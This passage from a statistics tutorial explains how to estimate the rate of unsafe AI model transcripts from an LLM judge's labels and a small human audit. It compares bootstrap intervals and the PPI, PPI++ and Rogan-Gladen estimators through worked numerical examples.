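or 1.7% to 4.9%. It extends further upwards because low rates come with small standard errors, which makes their T\* values large and negative. Unlike BCa, the method gives different answers on different scales. Applied to the logarithm of the rate and converted back, it gives 1.8% to 4.7%.

The method can be unstable because it divides by an estimated standard error. A resample without unsafe transcripts has a rate of zero and an estimated standard error of zero, so T\* is minus infinity. This almost never happens when the audit contains 15 unsafe transcripts. With three or fewer, more than 2.5% of resamples contain none, and the upper limit is infinite. In an audit of 100 with three unsafe transcripts, 4.8% of resamples would contain none. Software that discarded those resamples would report an upper limit of 6.4%, although about 11% of audits with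 a true rate of 6.4% would find three or fewer unsafe transcripts.

The studentized interval can do better than BCa when the standard error is more reliable. In a comment on DiCiccio and Efron's article, Canty, Davison and Hinkley simulated 1,600 data sets of 20 observations and estimated the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which measures the spread in the direction where the data vary most. The studentized 95% interval contained the true value in 94.1% of the data sets, BCa in 89.3% and the percentile interval in 85.5%. The studentized intervals did better partly because they were longer. BCa's error was nearly all at the upper limit, which was too low in 8.4% of the data sets instead of the correct 2.5%.

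A method can also have good average coverage even though its interval lengths are unstable. Efron compares a method that always makes the correct interval 10% too short with one that randomly makes it either a third too short or 50% too long. In the setting he considers, both cover the true value about 86% of the time, but every interval from the second method is substantially misleading. For a rate from a small audit, BCa therefore seems safer than the studentized interval, if the software handles ties properly.

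### Second-order accuracy

In theory, BCa and studentized intervals improve on the standard interval because their coverage errors shrink faster as the sample grows. In a 95% interval, the upper limit should exceed the true value in 97.5% of studies. The actual probabilities are

standard interval: 0.975 + (a term of order 1/√n)

BCa or studentized interval: 0.975 + (a term of order 1/n)

and the same holds for the lower limit. Statisticians call the slower rate first-order accuracy and the faster one second-order accuracy. Four times as much data halves a first-order error but divides a second-order error by four. Efron and Narasimhan (2021), in *Easy-to-Use Programs for Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, call this an order-of-magnitude improvement. Even so, Efron wrote in 2003 that neither kind of interval seemed to be widely used, and that even experienced statisticians seemed content with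 the standard one.

The definition treats each limit separately because errors at the two ends can offset each other. DiCiccio and Efron calculated 90% intervals for a correlation of 0.723 in 20 patients, assuming normal data. The exact interval was 0.47 to 0.86, and BCa matched it to two decimal places. The standard interval was 0.55 to 0.90, and the probabilities beyond its lower and upper limits were 12% and 1% instead of 5% each. The total, 13%, is close to the intended 10%, but the lower limit is far too high.

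Second-order accuracy describes how fast an interval's error shrinks as the sample grows, and does not guarantee a small error in a given study. When DiCiccio and Efron dropped the assumption of normal data and resampled the patients, BCa gave 0.55 to 0.85. Efron remarks that such intervals are typically too short in small samples. In another comment on the 1996 article, Leon Gleser noted that the sample size needed for a given accuracy can depend on the unknown true value. This matters for rare behaviour because, at a low rate, z0 and a depend almost entirely on the number of unsafe transcripts. An audit of 10,000 transcripts with 15 unsafe ones would need about the same correction as an audit of 500 with 15 unsafe ones.

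Even the faster 1/n error rate may not hold for counts. DiCiccio and Efron derive it from formulas that treat the estimate as continuous, but the audit's rate can only move in steps of 0.2 points. DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues (2021) explain in *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* that the usual proofs require Cramér's condition, which discrete data violate. The probability of a single count is of order 1/√n, which is larger than the 1/n error that second-order accuracy allows.

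In the audit, an evaluator who finds 15 unsafe transcripts reports a BCa upper limit of 4.8%. If the true rate is just below 4.8%, the limit is too low only when people find 14 or fewer, which happens in 1.8% of audits. If the true rate is just above 4.8%, the limit is also too low when they find 15, and the error rate jumps to 3.1%. An audit four times as large would have jumps about half as big, so this part of the error falls at the slower rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the audit size. Adjusting the percentiles cannot remove it, because each possible count still gives only one limit.

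### Statistical bias and judge bias

The bias that z0 measures is a property of an estimator's sampling distribution. It concerns how often the estimate is below the quantity that it would approach with unlimited data of the same kind. When a judge supplies the labels, that quantity is p, the probability that the judge flags a transcript, and not the unsafe rate θ. Writing p̂ for the observed share of flags, the total error has two parts:

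p̂ − θ = (p̂ − p) + (p − θ)

Resampling the judge's labels approximates the distribution of the sampling error, p̂ − p. It does not measure the difference p − θ, which comes from the judge's false alarms and misses, because the resamples reuse labels that already contain those errors.

BCa barely changes the interval for the raw judge rate and does not remove the judge's bias. For the observed rate of 4.38%, both z0 and a are about 0.007, so a 95% interval uses the 2.8th and 97.7th percentiles. This raises the limits by roughly one flag, or 0.01 percentage points, leaving the interval at about 4.0% to 4.8%. At a true unsafe rate of 3%, the judge's bias is one percentage point, a hundred times the adjustment. As an estimate of the true unsafe rate θ, the judge's rate would have a z0 of about −5, because it would almost never fall below θ. The bootstrap gives 0.007 because it compares the resampled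 judge rates with the observed judge rate instead of with θ.

Statistical bias often shows up in the resamples. Efron describes an analysis of 1,391 HIV genomes in which the original estimate of a spread was 1.20, but 43 of 50 resampled estimates were larger, with an average of 1.37. He took the mismatch as a sign that something was wrong. Resampling does not reveal the judge's errors in this way, since the resampled rates centre on 4.38% whether the judge is accurate or not.

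Antibody surveys have the same problem, with a blood test in place of the judge. DiCiccio and colleagues reanalysed an April 2020 survey in Santa Clara County, California, in which 50 of 3,300 people (1.5%) tested positive for coronavirus antibodies. BCa gives an interval of about 1.1% to 2.0% for that raw rate. But the test had flagged two of 401 blood samples known to be free of the antibodies, so about 16 of the 50 positives would be false. After correcting for the test's measured error rates, they estimated that 1.2% of people had been infected, with a BCa interval of 0.1% to 2.0%, which still undercovered in their simulations. The lower limit fell because they had changed the estimate and included the uncertainty in the test's error rates.

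## Estimators that correct the judge with human labels

People found 3.0% of the 500 audited transcripts unsafe. The judge flagged 4.0% of the same transcripts and 4.4% of the 9,500 unaudited ones. Four of the ways to combine these three percentages give estimates between 3.0% and 3.5%, with standard errors between 0.57 and 0.89 percentage points. These standard errors assume a random audit and independent transcripts, but independence is doubtful if an evaluator wants the rate for new scenarios.

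In the formulas below, h is the human unsafe rate in the audit (3.0%), j is the judge's unsafe rate in the audit (4.0%) and p̂ is the judge's unsafe rate in the judge-only transcripts (4.4%). The audit has n transcripts and the judge-only set has N.

The simplest estimate is h, which ignores the judge. Its variance, θ(1 − θ)/n, comes entirely from the audit, and its standard error is 0.76 points. The other three estimators are meant to improve on h by using the 9,500 transcripts that no human has read.

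### Adding the rectifier

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, addressed scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions, such as predicted protein structures. Their method, PPI, takes the average prediction and corrects it by the average error found where both are available. For an unsafe rate, the correction is the rectifier, the average of human label minus judge label in the audit. With unsafe coded as 1 and safe as 0, each false alarm contributes −1, each miss contributes +1 and every other transcript contributes nothing. Eight false alarms and three misses give −5/500, or −1.0 points. The estimate is

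θ̂(PPI) = p̂ + (h − j) = 4.4% + (3.0% − 4.0%) = 3.4%

When the audit is random, this estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. Both p̂ and j have the expected value p, the probability that the judge flags a transcript, so they cancel on average and leave θ. However, the evaluator must fix the judge before seeing the audit. Arawjo warns that even adjusting the judge's prompt after looking at the disagreements makes the judge fit the audited transcripts too well, and the rectifier then understates the judge's errors on other transcripts.

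Because the audit and the judge-only transcripts are separate sets, their variances add:

Var(PPI) = Var(human label − judge label)/n + p(1 − p)/N

The judge's labels differ from the human labels on 11 of 500 transcripts, so the average squared difference is 0.022. Subtracting the square of the average difference leaves a variance of 0.0219. Dividing by 500 gives the audit's contribution to the variance of the estimate, 0.438 squared percentage points. The judge-only transcripts add 0.044 × 0.956/9,500, or 0.044 squared points. The standard error is √0.482 = 0.69 points, and 91% of the variance comes from the audit.

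PPI improves on the audit alone because the disagreements vary less than the human labels, whose variance is 0.0291. When unsafe behaviour is rare, the variance of the disagreements is close to the judge's error rate, and the variance of the human labels is close to the unsafe rate. PPI therefore helps, roughly, if the judge makes fewer errors than there are unsafe transcripts. The example only just meets this condition, with 11 errors and 15 unsafe transcripts. With 13 false alarms instead of eight, the standard error would be about 0.83 points, and the evaluator would do better to use the audit alone.

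### Inverting the judge's error rates

An older correction comes from epidemiology. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how many people have a disease when the screening test makes mistakes. They started from the equation that gives the judge's rate here, p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0), and solved it for θ:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

With the audit's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 98.35%, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is

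(0.0440 + 0.9835 − 1) / (0.9835 + 0.8000 − 1) = 0.0275 / 0.7835 = 3.5%

The numerator subtracts the 1.65% of transcripts that the judge would flag even if all were safe. Dividing by the denominator, Youden's J, scales up the remainder.

Lee and colleagues recommend this estimator for reporting evaluations with a judge. They give its approximate variance as

[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/n0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/n1] / J²

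where n0 and n1 are the numbers of safe and unsafe transcripts in the audit, 485 and 15. In squared percentage points, the judge-only transcripts contribute 0.072, the estimated specificity 0.507 and the estimated sensitivity 0.214. The standard error is 0.89 points, or 0.86 if the evaluator puts the audit's 3.0% into the formula for θ instead of 3.5%.

The specificity adds more uncertainty to the corrected rate than the sensitivity does, even though the audit measures it far more precisely, with a standard error of 0.6 points compared with 10 for the sensitivity. This is because an error in the specificity affects the correction for safe transcripts, which are nearly all of them, while an error in the sensitivity affects it only for the few unsafe ones.

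On these figures, an evaluator who applied the Rogan-Gladen correction would have a less precise estimate than one who discarded the judge's labels.

### One formula with different weights

The Rogan-Gladen estimator looks unlike PPI, but the two differ only in how strongly they react to one number. Within the audit, the estimated error rates reproduce the judge's rate exactly, so j = h·q̂1 + (1 − h)(1 − q̂0). Substituting this into the Rogan-Gladen formula gives

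θ̂(Rogan-Gladen) = h + (p̂ − j)/Ĵ

where Ĵ is the audit's estimate of J. PPI is h + (p̂ − j), and the audit alone is h. All three are cases of

θ̂(λ) = h + λ(p̂ − j)

with a weight λ of 1/0.7835 = 1.28 for Rogan-Gladen, 1 for PPI and 0 for the audit alone. The judge flagged 0.4 points more of the judge-only transcripts than of the audited ones, which suggests that the audit happened to include slightly too few unsafe transcripts. The weight determines how much of that gap the evaluator adds to the human rate.

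Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, proposed choosing the weight that minimises the variance. For a fixed weight, the estimate remains unbiased and its variance is

Var θ̂(λ) = Var(human label − λ × judge label)/n + λ²·p(1 − p)/N

This is a quadratic in λ, with its minimum at

λ\* = Cov(human label, judge label) / [(1 + n/N)·p(1 − p)]

In the audit, the covariance is 12/500 − 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.0228 and the variance of the judge's labels is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. The best weight is therefore

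0.0228 / (1.0526 × 0.0384) = 0.56

and the estimate is 3.0% + 0.56 × 0.4 points = 3.2%. Its standard error is 0.57 points.

| Estimator | Weight | Estimate | Variance from the audit | Variance from judge-only transcripts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 0 | 3.0% | 0.582 | 0 | 0.76 points |
| PPI | 1 | 3.4% | 0.438 | 0.044 | 0.69 points |
| PPI++ | 0.56 | 3.2% | 0.312 | 0.014 | 0.57 points |
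| Rogan-Gladen | 1.28 | 3.5% | 0.721 | 0.072 | 0.89 points |

The variances are in squared percentage points. In every row, the audit accounts for more than 90% of the total variance. The usual 95% interval for PPI++, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 2.1% to 4.3%, compared with 1.5% to 4.5% for the audit alone. Resampling can replace this normal approximation.

Software may report a slightly different weight. The formula that Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic used in their experiments computes the variance of the judge's labels from all 10,000 transcripts, which makes the weight 0.52. The estimate still rounds to 3.2%, and the standard error still rounds to 0.57 points because the estimator's variance changes little near its minimum. Estimating the weight from the same audit introduces a small bias, which disappears as the audit grows.

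The best weight is well below 1 because a flag is weak evidence of unsafe behaviour. In the audit, 12 of the 20 flagged transcripts (60%) were unsafe, as were 3 of the 480 that the judge passed (0.6%). One more flag therefore predicts about 0.59 more unsafe transcripts. The weight on a flag is 1 in PPI and 1.28 in Rogan-Gladen. The best weight is 0.59 × 0.95, or about 0.56, where 0.95 is the share of transcripts outside the audit.

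A random audit and the remaining transcripts have the same expected unsafe rate, so the gap between 4.0% and 4.4% is due to chance, including chance variation in the number of false alarms. Rogan-Gladen's larger weight magnifies that noise. The larger weight is useful when the audit comes from a different source and its unsafe rate really differs, because a real increase of 0.51 points would raise the judge's rate by only 0.4.

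### Why the ranking holds in general

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI has a smaller asymptotic variance than Rogan-Gladen. The asymptotic variance describes an estimator's precision when samples are large. Their proof assumes that

- the transcripts are independent draws from one population
- the choice of transcripts to audit does not depend on either label
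- the audit and the judge-only set grow in a fixed proportion
- the judge is better than chance, so that J is positive, and the unsafe rate is neither 0 nor 1.

The judge's error rates can differ between kinds of transcript. Sensitivity and specificity can be averages over easy and hard cases if the audit is a random sample of both.

Chen and colleagues subtract one variance from the other and show that neither part of the difference can be negative. The common formula offers a shorter route. Because the variance is quadratic in the weight, it can be written as

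Var θ̂(λ) = Var θ̂(λ\*) + (λ − λ\*)²·p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/N)

so an estimator's variance depends only on how far its weight is from the best one. The best weight is the unsafe share among flagged transcripts minus the unsafe share among passed ones, multiplied by the share outside the audit. A difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so λ\* is below 1. Rogan-Gladen's weight, 1/J, is above 1 for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. PPI's weight of 1 therefore always lies between the two and is closer to the best weight. Rogan-Gladen has to estimate J, but in large samples the error hardly matters because it multiplies p̂ − j, which is itself close to zero.

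By the same formula, PPI improves on the audit alone when the best weight is above 1/2, and Rogan-Gladen does when it is above 1/(2J), which is 0.64 in the example. The example's best weight of 0.56 is just above PPI's threshold but below Rogan-Gladen's.

Chen and colleagues' other main result concerns the efficient estimator, the one with the smallest asymptotic variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve with these data. They reason that the data contain two kinds of information. All 10,000 transcripts show how often the judge flags, and the audit shows how likely a transcript is to be unsafe given the judge's label. Write μ for that probability. The efficient estimator replaces every judge label with its estimated μ, takes the average, and adds the average remaining error in the audit. That error is zero here because the two values of μ are themselves averages from the audit.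 With 438 flags and 9,562 passes, the estimate is

(438 × 0.600 + 9,562 × 0.00625) / 10,000 = 3.2%

To prove that nothing can do better, Chen and colleagues use the fact that, in large samples, the error of any well-behaved estimator is an average of one contribution per transcript. For the efficient estimator, the contribution is

μ − θ + (A / share audited) × (human label − μ)

where A is 1 for an audited transcript and 0 otherwise. Any other valid estimator has the same contributions plus an extra term that is uncorrelated with them. The extra term adds variance and carries no information about θ.

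PPI implicitly sets μ to 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, which is correct only for a perfect judge. PPI++ allows μ to be any linear function of the judge's label. Because a yes-or-no label has only two values, a straight line can fit any μ, so the optimally weighted PPI++ matches the efficient estimator. In the example, where the weight is 0.56, the two estimates are identical to the last digit.

The match can fail when the judge gives a score instead of a yes-or-no label. If the chance of unsafe behaviour is low for scores of 1 to 4 and rises steeply at 5, a straight line fits poorly. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with a three-level score, PPI++ kept its coverage but produced wider intervals than methods that allowed a curve. Even for yes-or-no labels, the estimator is efficient only among those that use just the two labels. An evaluator who also used each transcript's length or topic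 might do better.

### How much the choice matters in practice

Chen and colleagues simulated 2,000 items with 20, 100 or 200 human labels on average, true rates from 10% to 90%, and judges with sensitivity and specificity between 60% and 80%. When the two error rates were equal, the intervals from PPI++ and the efficient estimator were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++, because J was 0.2 and the variance formula divides by J². These judges had much lower specificity than the example judge, and the behaviour they graded was much more common.

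The test on real data used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. It covered three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, treated a random 10% of the votes as the audit, and used two language models as judges. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals from PPI++ covered the true win rate about 90% of the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. PPI's intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide, and Rogan-Gladen's were 0.76 to 0.96 wide.

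The comparison did not include an estimate from the human votes alone. With a win rate near one half, the textbook 90% interval from 41 to 49 votes is only about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the judges appear to have added no precision. Both judges were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. In theory, PPI++ is never less precise than the audit alone in large samples, but an audit of fewer than 50 votes may be too small for this to hold.

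### What the judge is worth in human labels

Putting the best weight into the variance formula gives

Var(PPI++) = [θ(1 − θ)/n] × [1 − ρ²(1 − share audited)]

where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge labels. The first factor is the variance of the audit alone. Each audited transcript is therefore worth

1 / [1 − ρ²(1 − share audited)]

human labels without a judge. In the example,

ρ = 0.0228 / √(0.0291 × 0.0384) = 0.68

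so ρ² is 0.47. With 5% of the transcripts audited, each label is worth 1.79, and 500 labels do the work of nearly 900. By the same measure, PPI turns 500 labels into about 600 and Rogan-Gladen turns them into about 370.

Running the judge on an unlimited number of transcripts would reduce the standard error only from 0.57 points to 0.56. Each human label would then be worth 1/(1 − ρ²) = 1.87 labels used without the judge. If people labelled another 500 of the existing transcripts, the standard error would fall to 0.41 points.

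The value of a judge also depends on how common the unsafe behaviour is. The correlation satisfies

ρ² = J²·θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

so the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is worth less when unsafe transcripts are rare and false alarms make up most of its flags.

| True unsafe rate | ρ² | Best weight | Human labels that 500 audited transcripts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.26 | 0.31 | 660 |
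| 3% | 0.47 | 0.56 | 900 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.78 | 1,290 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1,440 |

At a true rate of 1%, the best weight is below one half, so PPI is less precise than the audit alone. Its standard error would be 0.62 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for the audit and 0.39 for PPI++. Correcting the judge in the simplest way, with PPI, could therefore reduce precision for models that are nearly safe.

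As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. In simulations of common statistical tests with 1,000 judged items, a ρ² of 0.4 made each human label worth 1.57 labels on average and 1.36 in the least favourable setting. At 0.2, the least favourable setting gave 1.06, which would hardly justify the effort of building a judge. For yes-or-no labels, Arawjo equates ρ² thresholds of 0.4 and 0.2 with Cohen's kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43.

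The example judge passes, with a ρ² of 0.47 and a kappa of 0.67. But with the same error rates, its ρ² would reach 0.4 only if the true unsafe rate were above about 2.1%, and would fall below 0.2 if the rate were under about 0.7%. A judge validated on a collection rich in unsafe transcripts may therefore be much less useful in the evaluation itself. Arawjo suggests planning the number of human labels using a plausible ρ² from an earlier validation or a range of values. For rare behaviour, it seems safer to start from the sensitivity, the specificity and a guess at the unsafe rate.

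Rogan-Gladen needs a better judge, because it improves on the audit alone only if ρ²(1 − share audited) is above one half. In the example, this product is 0.44. Lee and colleagues derived an equivalent condition for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity and an unlimited number of judged transcripts. Sensitivity and specificity must both be at least 85% when the true rate is 50%, and at least about 97% when it is 3%.

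### The survey-sampling version

Survey statisticians had the same estimators decades earlier. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that PPI for an average is algebraically identical to an estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976, and that PPI++ corresponds to the generalised regression estimator. Mozer argues that the literature on PPI has not fully acknowledged this, although Angelopoulos and colleagues had identified their estimator of an average as the difference estimator. PPI added extensions to many other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients, and convenient software.

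The older theory is useful for an evaluator who wants the unsafe rate in the batch of 10,000 itself. It treats all the labels as fixed and regards the choice of audit as the only source of chance. The judge's rate on the whole batch, 4.38%, then has no sampling error, and the variance of the difference estimator is

(1 − share audited) × Var(human label − judge label)/n

This gives a standard error of 0.65 points for PPI and 0.54 for the regression estimator, compared with 0.74 for the audit alone. Because the evaluator chose the audit at random, these standard errors are valid even if the transcripts are not independent.

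Mozer also warns against using one rectifier for two groups that the evaluator wants to compare. In the earlier example, two models are both unsafe 3% of the time, but the judge's rates for them are 4.0% and 5.3%. A rectifier from an audit that combines equal numbers of transcripts from both models would be about −1.65 points. The corrected rates would be about 2.35% and 3.65%, so the false difference would still be 1.3 points. A larger combined audit would not reduce it. With a separate rectifier for each model, both corrected rates would be 3% on average, but each rectifier would be estimated from only that model's share of the human labels.

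## Resampling the judged and the audited transcripts together

An interval for the corrected rate has to allow for chance in both sets of transcripts, the 500 that people audited and the 9,500 that only the judge labelled. Zrnic (2024), in *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap*, does this by resampling each set separately and recalculating the correction every time. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses the same two-part scheme. For the PPI estimate of 3.4%, the steps are:

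1. Draw 500 transcripts with replacement from the audit, keeping each transcript's human label and judge label together.
2. Draw 9,500 transcripts with replacement from the judge-only set.
3. Take the judge's rate in the second draw, add the human rate in the first draw and subtract the judge's rate in the first draw.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

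Suppose one resample of the audit contains 14 unsafe transcripts (2.8%) and 23 flags (4.6%), and the matching resample of the judge-only set contains 409 flags (4.3%). The corrected rate for that resample is 4.3% + 2.8% − 4.6% = 2.5%. Over many resamples, the standard error is 0.69 points, the same as the variance formula gave. The percentile interval is 2.0% to 4.7%, compared with 1.6% to 4.6% from the audit alone.

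For a rate, the bootstrap only confirms the formula, but step 3 also works for other quantities. If θ̂ is any ordinary estimator, such as a median harm score or the correlation between harm and response length, the corrected estimate in each resample is

θ̂(judge-only transcripts, judge labels) + θ̂(audit, human labels) − θ̂(audit, judge labels)

### Why the method works

Zrnic uses standard bootstrap theory to argue that the method is valid. As the data grow, the term with human labels approaches the true value, and the two terms with judge labels cancel in the limit, as they do on average in PPI. If the ordinary estimator is approximately normal in large samples, then under mild conditions the corrected one is too, and the percentile interval has the right coverage.

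The argument assumes that the audited and judge-only transcripts are independent draws from one population, that the two sets are independent of each other, and that the judge was fixed beforehand. If the 10,000 transcripts in the example were independent draws, choosing 500 at random would split them into two sets that meet these conditions. But transcripts from the same scenario usually depend on one another, so the bootstrap has to resample each scenario's transcripts as a group to give an interval that applies to new scenarios.

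Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, instead draw 10,000 transcripts from the whole file, so the number of audited ones varies from resample to resample, typically by about 22 in either direction. They prove that coverage approaches the stated level as the data grow, whatever the quality of the predictions. Their faster version replaces the resampling of the large set with draws from a normal distribution. For a simple rate, drawing the number of flags from a binomial distribution with 9,500 trials is just as fast and is equivalent to resampling.

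### Tests on real data

Zrnic tested the method on data sets in which every item had a true label. Each of 100 trials hid most of the labels at random and built a 90% interval from 1,000 resamples. The task most like estimating an unsafe rate was estimating the share of galaxies with spiral arms, using human labels for some images and a neural network's predictions for the rest. The bootstrap intervals had approximately the right coverage. They were nearly the same width as those from the PPI formula and much narrower than those from human labels alone.

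Results varied more on other tasks. For an odds ratio in protein data, the bootstrap intervals were slightly wider than the formula's. For the median of a gene-expression measurement, they were much narrower, improving on PPI by about as much as PPI improved on human labels alone. For a logistic regression of health insurance on income, the bootstrap intervals had slightly less than their intended coverage. Zrnic suggests that more resamples might fix this, but the shortfall could also be chance, since a coverage of 90% measured in 100 trials has a standard error of three points.

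Kluger and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each of seven regression problems. Their 90% intervals had coverage close to 90% in most of the problems and somewhat higher in the others. Each simulation had at least 500 expected human labels, so these results provide little evidence about smaller audits.

### Three wrong ways to resample

Small changes to the resampling code can produce a very different interval. The table applies three faulty schemes to the example.

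| What the evaluator resamples | Standard error | 95% interval | What the scheme omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited pairs and judge-only transcripts (correct) | 0.69 points | 2.0% to 4.7% | – |
| All judge labels, with no correction | 0.20 points | 4.0% to 4.8% | The judge's bias and the uncertainty in correcting it |
| Judge-only transcripts, with a fixed rectifier | 0.21 points | 3.0% to 3.8% | The sampling error of the rectifier |
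| Judge-only transcripts, and the audit's human and judge labels separately | 1.18 points | 1.1% to 5.7% | The covariance between human and judge labels |

Resampling only the judge's labels treats its predictions as if they were true labels. Zrnic tested this treatment of predictions on two correlations in US census data, between age and income and between income and health insurance. The intervals were very narrow and their coverage was zero.

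Holding the rectifier fixed is a subtler mistake, because the interval is still centred on the corrected estimate. An evaluator might calculate the correction of −1.0 points once and subtract one point from every resampled judge rate. This leaves out the variance from the audit, which is 91% of the total, and gives an interval of only 0.4 points either way. Since the true standard error is 0.69 points, that interval would contain the true rate in only about 45% of studies.

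The pairing breaks if the code draws one set of row numbers for the audit's human labels and another for its judge labels. An audit with many unsafe transcripts usually has many flags too, so much of the chance variation cancels when the evaluator subtracts one rate from the other. Drawing the labels separately removes this cancellation. The interval then almost always covers the true rate, but it is wider than the interval from the audit alone, even if the judge is perfect, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the judge is useless.

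### Choosing the weight in PPI++

PPI++ multiplies both judge terms by a weight, which the evaluator has to estimate. Zrnic does this with a preliminary bootstrap, setting the weight to

Cov(judge's rate in audit, human rate in audit) / [Var(judge's rate in audit) + Var(judge's rate in judge-only set)]

where the covariance and variances are taken across resamples. In squared percentage points, the example gives 0.456/(0.768 + 0.044) = 0.56, the same as the earlier formula. Zrnic then keeps this weight for every resample in the main bootstrap, and the resulting interval is 2.1% to 4.4%. Kluger and colleagues also use one weight throughout, and their proof requires only that it settle on some fixed value as the data grow.

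Keeping the weight fixed breaks the rule that each resample should repeat the whole calculation. This is harmless in large samples, because the weight multiplies the gap between the judge's two rates, which tends to zero. In the example the gap is 0.4 points, and recomputing the weight in every resample raises the standard error from 0.57 to about 0.60 points and moves each confidence limit by no more than about 0.1 points. The standard error rises because the judge flagged a larger share of the judge-only transcripts than of the audited ones, so the estimate depends more on the unsafe share among flagged transcripts, which the audit measures from only 20 cases. If the judge had flagged a smaller share of the judge-only transcripts instead, recomputing would have lowered the standard error.

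The problem is more serious with few labels, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch*. The usual variance formula treats the estimated weight as known, so it always shows a gain in precision over human labels alone, even when the judge's labels are unrelated to the truth. In their test on protein data with 20 labels, the PPI++ intervals covered the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the human labels alone.

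Mani and colleagues also derive the bias that comes from using the same labels for the weight and the estimate. For a yes-or-no judge and a very large judge-only set, their formula reduces to

−(unsafe share among flagged − unsafe share among passed) × (1 − 2p) / n

where p is the judge's flag rate. This is about −0.1 points for the audit of 500 and −1.1 points for an audit of 50. It applies when the software takes the variance of the judge's labels from the large set. If the variance comes from the audit, as in the example's weight of 0.56, the estimate is simply the average of the two unsafe shares, weighted by how often the judge flags and passes. That average has no such bias as long as the audit contains both flagged and passed transcripts.

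Mani and colleagues remove the bias by splitting the audit in half, estimating a weight on each half, applying it to the other half and averaging the two results. However, each weight is then estimated from half as many labels. Arawjo found that this method kept false positives slightly closer to 5% than his own did when the audit was random, but gave wider intervals and failed badly when the audit was not random.

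Arawjo's method recomputes the weight on 800 resamples of the audit and records the share in which it is at least one half. It then moves the original weight towards that share, strongly for an audit of 20 transcripts and hardly at all for one of 500, and includes the weight's sampling variance in the interval. In the example, this would add only 0.002 squared points to a variance of 0.33. Recomputing the weight adds more because it also includes the correlation between errors in the weight and errors in the rest of the estimate. For an audit of several hundred transcripts, recomputing the weight from the audit's own labels therefore seems the better default.

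### When only this batch matters

An evaluator who wants the unsafe rate in these 10,000 transcripts, and not in new ones, should resample less. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) starts from an identity that holds for any judge:

unsafe rate in the batch = judge's rate in the batch + average of (human label − judge label) over the batch

The estimate is again 3.4%. The first term is known to be 4.38%, so the bootstrap should hold it fixed and resample only the audited pairs.

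That gives a standard error of 0.66 points, which is still slightly too large. Drawing with replacement treats the audit as a sample from an endless supply, but people have read 5% of this batch. To correct for this, the evaluator can copy each audited pair 20 times to make an artificial batch of 10,000, then draw 500 from it without replacement. The standard error falls to 0.65 points, which matches the survey-sampling formula, and the usual normal interval is 2.1% to 4.6%.

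The ordinary two-part bootstrap makes the interval for this target a little too wide, because it also allows for variation in the batch itself. Kluger and colleagues saw this effect in one of their tests, where each simulation drew 7,500 proteins without replacement from a data set of only 10,802. They treated the value for the full data set as the truth, and the intervals covered it more than 90% of the time. Zrnic's tests also took the whole data set as the truth, which made good coverage slightly easier to achieve.

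Using an interval for the batch to describe new scenarios is the more dangerous mistake, because the interval can be far too narrow. Mozer advises analysts to choose the target deliberately.

### Audits that oversample flagged transcripts

In a random audit, most of the transcripts people label are ones the judge passed, and nearly all of those are safe. Since the judge has already labelled the whole batch, the evaluator could instead randomly choose 100 of the 438 flagged transcripts and 400 of the 9,562 passed ones. Suppose people find that 60 of the 100 flagged transcripts and 3 of the 400 passed ones are unsafe. The raw share is 63 out of 500, or 12.6%, which is far too high an estimate for the batch because the audit overrepresents flagged transcripts.

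The remedy is to weight each label by the inverse of its probability of selection. A flagged transcript had a probability of 100/438, so it represents 4.38 transcripts, and a passed one represents 9,562/400, or 23.9. The estimate is

(60 × 4.38 + 3 × 23.9) / 10,000 = 3.3%

The evaluator applies the same weights to the differences between human and judge labels when calculating the rectifier. The PPI++ weight has no effect in this design because every transcript in a stratum (here, the flagged or the passed transcripts) has the same judge label, which cancels out of the correction.

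Each bootstrap resample should match the audit design by drawing, with replacement, 100 of the audited flagged transcripts and 400 of the audited passed ones, with each transcript keeping its weight. This gives a standard error of 0.46 points. Drawing 500 from the combined audit would give 0.51, because the number of flagged transcripts would vary between resamples even though the evaluator had fixed it at 100.

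When estimating the rate for this batch, correcting for the share of each stratum that people have read reduces the standard error to 0.45 points. When estimating the rate for new transcripts, the evaluator also has to redraw the number of flags in the 10,000, which raises the standard error to 0.48. The random audit of the same size gave 0.57 with PPI++. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the three unsafe transcripts that the judge passed, each of which adds 0.24 points to the estimate.

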